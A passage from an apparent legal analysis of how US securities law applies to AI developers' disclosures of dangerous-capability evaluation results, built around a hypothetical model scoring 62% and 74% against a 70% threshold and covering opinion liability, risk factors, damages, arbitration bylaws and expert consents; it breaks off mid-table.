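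An investor also has to show how an accurate score was misleading. Cooley's *In re Nektar Therapeutics* (2022) describes a suit over early drug trial results that investors said relied on outlier data. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the investors had not adequately explained what the trial would have shown without the outlier or why the difference would have mattered.

Most complaints about weak elicitation would fail because the investor has to say what score better prompting would have produced, and usually nobody knows. Model M is different because its developer did a second run with stronger elicitation. The investor can point to that run's score of 74%, which is twelve points higher than the first and above the 70% threshold.

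Developers could answer, as Sanofi did, that investors understand how such tests work. This argument is probably weaker for AI, because a regulator has published guidance on drug trials for decades, while AI evaluation methods change from one model to the next. Many buyers in a large public offering have also probably never heard of elicitation.

A caveat helps more when it is in the same document as the score. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over a drug company's marketing slogan, even though the FDA had sent the company a warning letter about it. A&O Shearman's *Dismissal Of Putative Class Action Against Pharmaceutical Company* explains that courts expect reasonable investors to read entire documents for caveats and disclaimers. Cooley, which represented the company, adds in *Ninth Circuit Deems Company's Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud*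 (2025) that such a letter does not by itself prove a statement false. A developer can rely on this expectation about investors if it puts the score and its conditions on the same page of a prospectus. It is less clear whether the developer can do so if the conditions appear only in a system card on its website.

### When the result is an opinion

Developers often report a judgment instead of a score, such as "we believe the model does not cross the threshold". The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued under Section 11.

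As Giuffra, Frawley and colleagues (2015), in *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Opinions in Registration Statements*, explain, Section 11 covers both untrue statements and omissions that make a statement misleading, and the Supreme Court considered how each applies to opinions. A sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the company can still be liable in any of three situations:

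- It did not actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion includes a supporting fact that is untrue. (The Court's example was a manufacturer that believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a patented technology its competitors lack. If it has no such technology, it can be liable.)
- It left out facts about the basis for the opinion, such as what it had investigated or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement.

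The Court limited the last of these. Investors can expect an opinion to fit fairly well with the information the company has, but not that every known fact will support it. A company that believes its conduct is lawful need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. It could be liable if it had consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but the Second Circuit applied the same tests to Rule 10b-5 claims in *Sanofi*, and the Ninth Circuit has since done so.

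#### The Mythos 5.2 judgment

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. *Omnicare* covers this kind of opinion. Nothing public suggests that the judgment was wrong or that Anthropic broke the law by publishing it.

The judgment is also relevant to investors because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, nine days before the company's registration statement took effect. Section 11 would cover the judgment only if it was part of that registration statement. Otherwise an investor would have to sue under Rule 10b-5.

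To show that Anthropic did not hold the opinion, an investor would need evidence such as internal messages in which the people responsible for the judgment wrote that the model had crossed CB-2. Disagreement among staff would not be enough. The strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, the general-access version of the same model, would not be enough either, because Anthropic already applies safeguards to models that may have reached the lower threshold.

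The supporting facts are easier to check. For example, the graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model. If the graders had actually said 40 days, Anthropic could not defend the 15-day figure by calling its conclusion a belief.

Whether an omitted fact makes an opinion misleading depends largely on how firmly the developer states that opinion. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic expressed "some uncertainty" about the same judgment for Mythos 5.1. Readers of these passages would expect some contrary evidence, so omitting some of it is less likely to make the opinion misleading. Investors would have a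 stronger claim if Anthropic had stated flatly that the model was below the threshold.

It also matters whether readers know what kind of evidence the judgment depends on. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgment depends on labor-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic did not present the judgment as the output of an automated test. If it had, leaving out the role of human assessment could have been misleading.

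The meaning of the threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. He called this a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others.

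"Does not cross CB-2" therefore meant something different in November than in June. A developer that secretly narrowed a threshold and then told investors that its new model was still below the threshold would face a serious risk of liability under *Omnicare*, since a reasonable investor would assume the standard was the same. Anthropic published its change, but a company that repeats such a judgment in a filing should probably include the current definition, or at least say that the definition has changed.

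### Warning about something that has already happened

Risk factors mostly describe what could happen. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though many of these disclosures were generic. A generic warning can be useless to investors without being misleading, but it becomes misleading when the company describes an event as a mere possibility despite knowing that it has already happened.

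*In re Alphabet* (9th Cir. 2021) is the clearest example. In March 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers access private profile data for about three years. Its lawyers warned in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' scrutiny. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had said in its previous annual report that privacy and security failures could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October.

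The Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue over Alphabet's quarterly reports. Google had fixed the flaw before Alphabet filed them, but the court did not accept that the fix kept the warnings from being misleading. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

*In re Facebook* (9th Cir. 2023) went further. Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. The majority held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the misuse of data as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without a decision, which left the ruling in place.

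Other courts may be more lenient. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in an unpublished 2015 decision that a warning about what may happen is not a claim about what is happening now. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, so developers have good reason to write their filings to meet its standard.

A developer's risk factor usually combines two events: a model gains a dangerous capability, and someone uses it to cause harm. The first can happen without the second. If Model M has already scored 74%, a warning that "future models could exceed our capability thresholds" presents something that has already happened as hypothetical, as Alphabet's warning did. A warning that "criminals could use our models to make a weapon" is still about the future if nobody has done so. Adding safeguards after the 74% result would reduce the risk of harm, but given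 *Alphabet*, the developer should not assume that it can still describe the capability as hypothetical.

Anthropic avoided this problem in the weapons passage of its prospectus by writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" such capabilities. SpaceX relied partly on a general disclaimer that its references to past events were only examples. A court would read that disclaimer together with everything else, including SpaceX's specific disclosures about investigations into Grok. But it probably would not protect a warning about a particular event that SpaceX knew had already occurred, because any company could then avoid the *Alphabet* ruling by adding one sentence to its filing.

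### General promises about safety

Developers also make broader statements, such as that safety is their highest priority or that they test their models rigorously. Courts often treat such statements as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and dismiss claims based on them. In *Alphabet*, the Ninth Circuit allowed the claims over the quarterly reports to proceed but rejected others over general commitments to privacy.

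Puffery turns into a factual claim when it includes something a court can check. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) discusses a suit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Cruise executives had said its cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan held that the first phrase was not actionable, because investors would understand it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The court held that the second was actionable because an industry standard gives Level 4 a technical definition.

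This suggests that naming a threshold is riskier than talking about safety in general. "We take biological risk seriously" is hard to test, but "below CB-2" and "not Critical" refer to published definitions, which would give a court a benchmark. That benchmark would be less precise than the one for Level 4, because the definitions are developers' own and partly matters of judgment.

The same case involved an ordinary half-truth. After one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but did not disclose that it had then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the accident to regulators, and the court used the regulatory record to assess what Cruise had told the public. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies on such disputes, expect investors to use reports under new state AI laws in the same way.

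General statements can also matter more because of their context. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let investors sue the coal company Massey Energy over its safety claims, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers. Massey had repeatedly promoted its safety record and published injury rates to support it. A developer that markets itself on safety should expect a similar argument, particularly if it cites test results as evidence.

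#### Generic statements and the share price

A statement that a court does not dismiss as puffery may still be too generic to support a class action, in which one suit covers all the investors who bought during a certain period. Investors in a Rule 10b-5 class action usually rely on a presumption that public misstatements affect the share price, so they do not each have to prove that they read the statement. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price.

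In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Its shares fell after news that it had allegedly sold clients investments while it or another client bet against them. The investors claimed that the general statements had kept the share price from falling earlier, not that they had raised it, and used the later drop as evidence of the size of that effect.

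The Supreme Court held that judges must consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the stock price. If the statement is general and the later news is specific, a price drop after the news is weaker evidence that the statement affected the price, because the news might have caused the same drop even if the company had never made the statement. On remand, the Second Circuit ended the class action in 2023.

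Suppose Model M's developer had said only that it "develops AI responsibly", and its shares fell 20% when a newspaper reported the 74%. Under *Goldman*, the developer would argue that investors were reacting to the test result and that the slogan had never affected the share price. This argument would be much weaker if the developer had said that Model M was below the 70% threshold, because the news would directly contradict that statement. Section 11 claims do not depend on the presumption of reliance, so *Goldman* helps a developer less when the misleading statement is in a prospectus.

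### Four ways to report Model M

Suppose the developer of Model M already has both results when it writes its S-1. As before, it holds back any model that scores above 70%, so the difference between the two results is very likely material. The head of testing thinks the second run crossed the threshold. Management sincerely disagrees because it thinks the tools in that run supplied part of the answers. The developer has not disclosed the 74% score in the system card or anything else it has published.

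| What the developer writes | Would it probably survive a Section 11 claim? |
| --- | --- |
| "Model M scored 62% on our biology test." | No |
| "Model M did not cross our 70% threshold." | No |
| "We believe Model M did not cross our 70% threshold." | Probably not |
| "Model M scored 62% with standard prompting and 74% with additional tools. Our threshold is 70%. Our head of testing believes the second run crossed it. We believe it did not, because the tools supplied part of the answers." | Yes, if it is true and complete |

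**The bare 62%** is accurate, but it is a half-truth. An investor would take it as the developer's best evidence about the model, and the developer knows of a higher result that changes the picture. The doubts about the second run do not justify leaving it out. Arena also had a scientific explanation for its rat tumors, and the court still held that it could not present its animal data as favorable without mentioning them. (The SEC took a similar view of Keurig's claims about recycling tests.)

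**"Did not cross"** is worse. If the developer's policy counts the highest score from any run, the sentence is false. If the policy counts only runs with standard prompting, the sentence is true but misleading if it omits the 74% score. The developer could defend it as an opinion, since courts sometimes treat a judgment as an opinion even without the words "we believe". That defense might work for a verbal threshold like CB-2, but it is unlikely to work for a numerical one, because comparing 74 with 70 requires no judgment.

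"We believe it did not cross" passes the first *Omnicare* test because management is sincere, and it contains no false supporting fact. But it omits facts about the basis for that belief. A reasonable investor would not expect a developer with this belief to have a run above the threshold and a head of testing who thinks the run counts. The developer would cite *Sanofi* and argue that the 74% result is just one fact pointing the other way. But the FDA's warnings in that case were compatible with Sanofi's optimism, while the threshold exists to catch results like the 74%.

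The same sentence might well not mislead investors if the threshold were defined in words rather than by a score, and if the biology task were one test among many. For example, Mythos 5.1's high scores on the two CB-2 tests did not contradict Anthropic's judgment, because readers of the system card could see that the judgment also depended on other evidence.

It also matters who knew about the 74% result. If the testing team had not told management, management's belief would still be sincere, but the company would have the information, and under *Omnicare* courts compare an opinion with what the company knows. If an outside evaluator had done the second run and not yet told the developer, the opinion would be consistent with all the information the developer had. Not knowing about the second run would not protect the developer under Section 11 if it had reported the 62% score alone, because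 the score is a statement of fact.

Reporting both runs lets investors see the conflict and decide how much weight to give it. The developer can be wrong about the tools and still avoid liability, as long as it believes its explanation and has a real basis for it. If nobody had checked whether the tools supplied answers, the explanation would falsely imply that someone had, just as a company's opinion that its conduct is legal would falsely imply that it had consulted a lawyer if it hadn't.

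The developer probably would not have to mention every internal disagreement. One junior tester's doubts, if the rest of the team disagreed, would resemble the junior lawyer's doubts in *Omnicare*. Disagreement from the head of testing matters much more to anyone relying on management's conclusion, because that person is responsible for the result.

The rest of the prospectus would have to be consistent with this account. A risk factor warning that "future models could approach our thresholds" would undercut it, because a current model has already scored above one. If the developer had not reported a third run that scored 79%, in which the tools could not have supplied any answers, even the fullest of the four versions would be a half-truth.

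## Who can be sued, by whom, and for how much

A misleading sentence about Model M could cost its developer nothing or billions of dollars, depending on which document contains it and how investors acquired their shares.

Rule 10b-5 already covers statements in system cards, blog posts and interviews, because it applies to statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of securities, and courts read that phrase broadly. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (2d Cir. 1998), the Second Circuit held that advertisements for an epilepsy drug in medical journals could support a fraud claim if market professionals used them to value the company's stock. A system card is similar, because it is written for specialists but analysts have good reason to read it.

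Investors can already sue over a result in a system card, but moving it into a filing gives them more ways to sue, some of them much easier to use.

| Route | Who can sue | Who is liable | State of mind | Reliance | Causation | Main defenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 11 (registration statement) | Buyers of the registered shares | Company, signers, directors, underwriters, named experts | Irrelevant for the company | Usually not needed | Defendant must prove the loss had another cause | Buyer knew the truth; due diligence, except for the company |
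| Section 12(a)(2) (prospectus) | Buyers in the public offering | Sellers | Seller must show reasonable care | Not needed | Defendant must prove the loss had another cause | Buyer knew the truth; reasonable care |
| Section 18 (filed reports) | Investors who traded in reliance on the statement | Anyone who made the statement or caused it | Defendant must show good faith and lack of knowledge | Investor must prove it | Investor must prove it | Good faith |
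| Rule 10b-5 (any public statement) | Buyers, sellers and the SEC | Whoever made the statement or took part in a fraudulent scheme | Scienter | Often presumed in class actions; the SEC need not prove it | Investor must prove it; the SEC need not | No scienter; no effect on the price |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (10-K and 10-Q) | The SEC, and prosecutors for crimes | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Mainly what the officer knew | Not needed | Not needed | Officer did not know of the error |
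| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) (sales of securities) | The SEC | Anyone who misleads buyers | Negligence | Not needed | Not needed | Reasonable care |

Section 12(a)(2) also covers what a company tells investors orally during a public offering. If an executive said at an investor presentation that Model M was below its threshold, buyers might have a claim even if this was not in the registration statement. A buyer who still owns the shares can return them for the purchase price plus interest.

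Section 18 is hard to use in a class action because each plaintiff must show that they relied on the misleading statement in the filing. A pension fund whose analyst read the 62% score in a 10-K before the fund bought shares could sue under it, but most small shareholders could not.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each 10-K and 10-Q, but not an S-1. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material error or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. A second certification covers the company's financial condition, and an officer who willfully signs a false one faces up to 20 years in prison.

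If nobody outside Model M's testing team knew about the 74% result, the officers could honestly certify the contents of the 10-K. But their certification of the disclosure controls might be wrong, because nobody had arranged for test results to reach the people who write the filings. Investors generally can't sue over a certification itself, but they often cite one as evidence of scienter. The Ninth Circuit has held that a signature alone is not enough to prove it.

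### When a 10-K becomes part of a registration statement

Companies that have filed their reports on time for a year can usually register new securities on Form S-3, a short form that incorporates the latest 10-K and the reports filed after it. Form S-8, which companies use for employees' shares, also incorporates these reports.

If Model M's developer reports the 62% result in a February 10-K, gets the 74% result in March and sells new shares on Form S-3 in April, the April sale sets a new effective date for the company and its underwriters. Under Section 11, a court would then judge the February text by what was true in April. The developer would need to add the new result to the documents for the April sale, even though the 10-K was accurate when it was filed.

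Under the current rules, Anthropic can't use Form S-3 until about the end of 2027, but Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already can. Alphabet and Meta have borrowed tens of billions of dollars through bond sales, and for them bonds are probably the most likely route to a Section 11 claim over an evaluation result. The damages might be small, however, because a bad test result wouldn't lower the price of a highly rated bond much unless it threatened the company's ability to repay.

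### Due diligence by directors and underwriters

Every defendant except the company can defend against a Section 11 claim by showing that they were careful. McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933* lists who must sign a registration statement: the company, its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accountant, and a majority of its board. The head of testing is not on the list, so the person who knows most about an evaluation may have no Section 11 liability, even though a director who has never seen a test log does.

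Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, directors and underwriters are not liable if, after a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. "Reasonable" here means the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. Directors and underwriters have less to check if the statement was made on an expert's authority, which could include an outside evaluator's results if the evaluator counts as an expert.

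In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held that the underwriters had not done enough because they questioned management but didn't check its answers against contracts and other company records. The court also rejected the defense of a director who had joined the board only about a month before the registration statement took effect.

To check the sentence "Model M scored 62% on our biology test", a careful underwriter would probably:

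- get a list of every run from the evaluation system itself, including abandoned runs, instead of accepting a summary
- confirm that the tested version is the one the company will sell, and compare the tools and computing budget in the test with what users will have
- read the threshold's definition as of the test date and ask whether it has changed
- interview the head of testing without management in the room
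- ask again, on the day the registration statement takes effect, whether anyone has obtained a new result

The first step would reveal the 74%. The fourth would reveal that the head of testing thinks the model crossed the threshold.

A bank is unlikely to have staff who can judge whether a model's answer to a virology question would help an attacker, so it would need to hire a specialist. The developer might refuse to hand over the transcripts, since a good plan for acquiring a pathogen is dangerous to circulate, but the specialist could read them at the developer's office. This review would cost little compared with the potential liability, but a bank that had never requested one might struggle to fit it into the last weeks before an offering.

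### Which buyers can use Section 11

Section 11 protects only people who acquired shares issued under the misleading registration statement. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. When the messaging company Slack listed its shares in 2019, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones could be sold from the start. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares but could not show that any were registered, so his Section 11 claim failed. The Supreme Court did not decide his Section 12(a)(2) claim, which the Ninth Circuit later rejected.

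Tracing is usually easy just after a conventional first offering. Existing shareholders typically agree not to sell for some months (a lock-up), so every share on the market comes from the offering. Once the lock-up ends, their unregistered shares mix with the registered ones. Brokers hold shares in pools and don't record which offering each share came from, so later buyers can rarely prove that their shares came from the registered offering.

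Unregistered shares can greatly outnumber registered ones. SpaceX estimated in its *S-1/A* that about 12.2 billion shares would become eligible for resale starting 90 days after its offering, subject to lock-ups. An investor who bought SpaceX shares well after that would probably have to sue under Rule 10b-5.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors cannot sue under Section 11 because they bought their shares in an unregistered private sale. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about 313 million Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for roughly $26 billion, at the same $83 a share that the public paid (Anthropic, 2026). If the prospectus had misled these companies, they could still sue under Rule 10b-5, but they would have to prove scienter.

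Investors suing under Section 11 must do so within a year of when they discovered the error or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the public offering. If a misleading statement in Anthropic's November 2026 registration statement came to light in 2030, it would be too late to sue under Section 11. Under Rule 10b-5, investors have two years from discovery, but no more than five years from the violation.

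### How much Anthropic could owe

After the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, Anthropic's offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Section 11 damages cannot exceed that amount, and would reach it only if the shares became worthless.

In a more moderate hypothetical case, investors sue over an error in the registration statement when the shares are worth $63. The damages for each share start from what the buyer paid, up to the offering price.

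| What the buyer did | Damages per share |
| --- | --- |
| Paid $83 and still owns the share | $20 |
| Paid $100 and still owns the share | $20, because the excess over $83 doesn't count |
| Paid $83 and sold at $75 before the suit | $8 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $75 after the suit began | $8 |
| Paid $83 and sold at $50 after the suit began | $20 |

If every share qualified for the full $20, the total would be:

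1.127 billion × ($83 − $63) = $22.54 billion

This is the maximum for the example, not a forecast. Anthropic would not owe damages for any part of the price drop that it could show had other causes. If it proved that a general decline in AI shares caused $12 of the $20 drop, the total would be about $9 billion. If buyers could then trace only half the shares, it would be $4.5 billion. For comparison, the Enron settlements, long the largest in a securities class action, totaled about $7.2 billion.

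The company is liable for the whole offering, including the 23.6 million shares sold by existing stockholders, from which it received no money. Each of the 22 banks that Anthropic listed as managing the offering is normally liable for at most the total price of the shares it underwrote. Outside directors who did not know about the error generally pay only the portion of the damages that reflects their own responsibility.

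### Proving scienter from logs and messages

Rule 10b-5 has no cap based on the offering price, and it covers people who bought unregistered shares or bought long after the offering. But investors must prove scienter, and a 1995 law requires the complaint itself to include specific facts that support a "strong inference" of it. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

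The same law normally stops investors from obtaining a company's internal documents until the judge decides whether the complaint is good enough. They therefore depend on former employees, leaks, journalists and whatever the company has published. In *Alphabet*, the investors learned from *The Wall Street Journal* about the Google lawyers' memo that was central to their case for scienter.

AI developers probably create better evidence than most companies. Evaluation software can record each run's date, model version, tools and score. Staff messages can show who learned of the score and what they thought it meant. For Model M, the most useful evidence would be a timeline showing the 74% run on 3 March, a message about it to the chief executive on 4 March, and a filing on 10 March that mentions only the 62% score.

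Even this might not be enough, because the developer would argue that management honestly thought the tools had supplied the answers. A message from the chief executive asking someone to check that theory would support the developer. A message proposing to keep the second run quiet until after the share sale would badly damage that defense. A good record of internal debate can therefore protect a developer that reached its conclusion honestly.

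Investors could also hire an expert to rerun the test on a released model. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit accepted a complaint against Nvidia that relied partly on an outside firm's estimate of the company's revenue from cryptocurrency miners. A rerun that scored 74% would help show that the 62% was misleading, but it wouldn't show what the developer knew when it filed.

### When the danger never materializes

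Investors must also prove loss causation, meaning that the misstatement caused their loss. In *Dura v. Broudo* (2005), a drug company's shareholders claimed that false statements about an asthma device had led them to pay too much for their shares. The Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough, because a buyer might sell the shares before the truth comes out.

Shareholders can recover only financial losses under Rule 10b-5. If nobody learns about Model M's 74% evaluation result and nobody misuses the model, they have no losses to recover, even if the risk of catastrophe was real.

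Investors would have the easiest case if a newspaper reported the 74% and the shares fell immediately. A government order to withdraw the model would make for a harder case. Investors would argue that the order was the hidden risk coming true, and the developer would blame politics. Anthropic could have made that argument about the June export-control order.

Damages are also limited if the share price rebounds quickly. Under the 1995 law, an investor who still holds the shares can't recover more than the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged. An investor who paid $100 a share could recover at most $5 a share if the price fell to $80 on the news but averaged $95 over those 90 days.

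Under Section 11, the defendant has to prove how much of a fall in the share price was not caused by the undisclosed result. If nobody can tell, the defendant may have to pay for the whole fall. A plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 may lose in the same situation, because that rule puts the burden on the plaintiff.

### What the SEC can do that investors cannot

The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. It could act over Model M even if the share price didn't move when the 74% became public. It can also subpoena evaluation logs and staff messages before it decides whether to sue.

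The SEC needs to prove only negligence for some charges. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that Section 17(a)(1), which prohibits fraudulent schemes, requires scienter. The Court held that scienter is not required under Section 17(a)(2), which prohibits obtaining money through a misleading statement, or Section 17(a)(3), which prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on buyers.

If someone on the finance team at Model M's developer copied the 62% from an old draft without asking about later runs, a private fraud claim would probably fail for lack of scienter. The SEC could use Section 17(a)(2) if the developer raised money using the document with that figure. It might use Section 17(a)(3) if the developer's filing process routinely left out runs with stronger elicitation. Neither provision requires scienter, but both require an offer or sale of securities. If the company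 wasn't selling securities, the SEC could still act on a misleading 10-K under its reporting rules, which don't require scienter either.

The SEC can seek penalties and court orders, have executives barred from running public companies, and charge people who knowingly or recklessly helped with a violation. Private investors cannot sue someone merely for helping. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has had the right to a jury trial, so the SEC can no longer impose those penalties through its own judges.

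The SEC's record on AI gives large developers little reason to expect the agency to sue them. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), two analysts at the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, counted 23 AI-related SEC actions in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all of them small. Most of the others concerned promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place.

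Investors also recover much more through their own suits than through SEC enforcement. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* put 2024 securities class-action settlements at $3.7 billion, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. Labaton is a law firm with an interest in the comparison because it brings such class actions, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A company that could stop class actions would remove most of its financial exposure.

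### Arbitration clauses and class-action bans

Few shareholders would sue alone. Someone with 100 Anthropic shares would have lost $2,000 in the example above, far less than one expert on AI evaluations would charge.

For decades, SEC staff discouraged companies from going public with clauses that sent shareholders' claims to private arbitration. In September 2025, the commission announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* that such a clause would no longer affect its decision to let a registration statement take effect. It relied on Supreme Court rulings that favor arbitration, including a 2013 decision that enforced an arbitration agreement even though pursuing an individual claim would cost more than the claimant could recover. The commission acknowledged that the two main securities rulings involved brokers and their customers, not companies and their shareholders.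 It took no position on whether any particular clause is enforceable.

SpaceX is the first major company to use the new policy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) explains that SpaceX's bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court, and send a dispute to arbitration only if a court rules that the Business Court can't hear it. The bylaws ban class actions in every forum and waive the right to a jury.

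In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that the Business Court would have to turn away Rule 10b-5 claims, which only federal courts can hear, and that those claims would end up in arbitration. Section 11 claims would stay in the Business Court because state courts can hear them too. The ban on class actions also covers claims against the offering's underwriters.

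Manesh thinks the ban is legally stronger in arbitration, where federal arbitration law supports it. The ban is weakest for Section 11 claims, which are the easiest for investors to win, because there it lacks that support and has to survive a provision of the 1933 act that voids any clause making investors waive compliance with the act.

The bylaws also let SpaceX pause all but the first claim if investors bring more than three similar ones within three years. The result of the first would indicate what the others are worth but wouldn't bind them, so SpaceX could not settle with everyone at once as it could in a class action. Lawyers told Law360 (*SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*) that someone will certainly challenge the arrangement in court, and that it could leave the company facing an impractical number of arbitrations.

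Natalia Renta, who opposes shareholder arbitration clauses, wrote in October 2026 that of the more than 330 companies that had gone public since the SEC changed its policy, only SpaceX had adopted one (*Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, Chief Investment Officer).

Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, made its registration statement public five days later. The SEC noted that a recent amendment to Delaware law may prohibit mandatory arbitration of investors' claims. A clause like SpaceX's would therefore be legally risky for Anthropic, although a company might argue that federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's. According to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026), Delaware's supreme court ruled in 2020 that a company's charter can require Section 11 claims to go to federal court. This milder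 restriction would still let shareholders bring a class action. Anthropic's incorporation in Delaware doesn't show whether its own charter restricts where or how shareholders can sue.

None of these clauses binds the SEC. If the courts uphold SpaceX's bylaws, the SEC and large funds that can afford to sue alone would be the main parties able to challenge a misleading statement about Grok.

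## Whether outside evaluators would let their findings be quoted

An underwriter would have less to check about Model M if the prospectus quoted an outside evaluator as an expert. But the evaluator would first have to agree in writing, and by agreeing it would become a potential defendant.

### What an expert takes on by consenting

Under Section 7 of the Securities Act, a company that names an expert in a registration statement as the author of a report must file that expert's written consent. This applies to accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". Rule 436 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Consents required in special cases*, applies the same requirement to any part of an expert's report that the company quotes or summarizes, and to information an expert has reviewed if the company presents it on the expert's authority.

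A related rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consent to use of material incorporated by reference*, extends the requirement to text that a registration statement incorporates from another filing. If a developer files a system card under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K and the card summarizes outside testers' results, the developer might need those testers' consent for its next share sale on Form S-3.

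Section 11(a)(4) makes a consenting expert liable to investors for its own part of the document. Like a director, the expert can defend itself by proving due diligence, and it can also show that the company misquoted it. But its liability does not depend on its fee. In the earlier example, a $20 fall in Anthropic's share price produced damages of up to $22.54 billion. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which is about 0.3% of those damages. The developer would normally pay most of the damages, and an expert that paid more than its share could claim contribution from the other defendants, though it would recover little from an insolvent developer.

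### Which testers count as experts

An AI tester probably has a "profession" in the statute's sense, though it could argue otherwise because nobody needs a license to evaluate AI models. Rating agencies aren't a licensed profession either, yet the SEC and commenters on its plans agreed that they were experts unless a rule exempted them, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011). A developer would quote METR or Apollo Research, both private testers, because investors would give weight to a specialist's name.

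METR does not write its reports to sell shares, but Section 7 also requires consent for an expert's report written for some other purpose, unless the SEC waives the requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application to dispense with consent*, the company must apply for a waiver before the registration statement takes effect and show by affidavit that getting consent is impracticable or an undue hardship. Hardship would be difficult to show if the company could leave the finding out. SEC staff often don't insist on consent for published market research that the company didn't commission, and they might treat a freely available evaluation the same way.

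Government testers are in a different position because Section 7 does not require consent to quote a "public official document or statement" that its author did not prepare for the filing. A published report by the UK AI Security Institute plausibly qualifies. If so, a developer could quote it without the institute's consent, and the institute would not be liable under Section 11(a)(4), which covers only experts who consented. Directors and underwriters would still get an easier defense, since under Section 11 it would depend only on whether they had reasonable grounds to think the official statement untrue.

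It is less clear whether the exception covers a foreign agency's blog post, or a finding that an agency sent privately to the developer. It is also unclear whether investors could sue an agency that did consent. The act's definition of "person" includes governments, but a plaintiff would still have to overcome sovereign immunity.

### Rewording the finding

A developer can often avoid the consent rules by adopting the finding as its own. SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC covers a company that has bought a business and must divide the price among the acquired assets. The company doesn't need an outside expert's consent if it attributes the figures to itself, even if it says it relied partly on the expert's report.

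Suppose an outside evaluator ran the second test on Model M and got the 74%.

| Sentence in the S-1 | Does the developer need consent? |
| --- | --- |
| "[Evaluator] tested Model M and measured a score of 74%." | Yes |
| "[Evaluator] reviewed our biology results, which we present in reliance on its expertise." | Yes |
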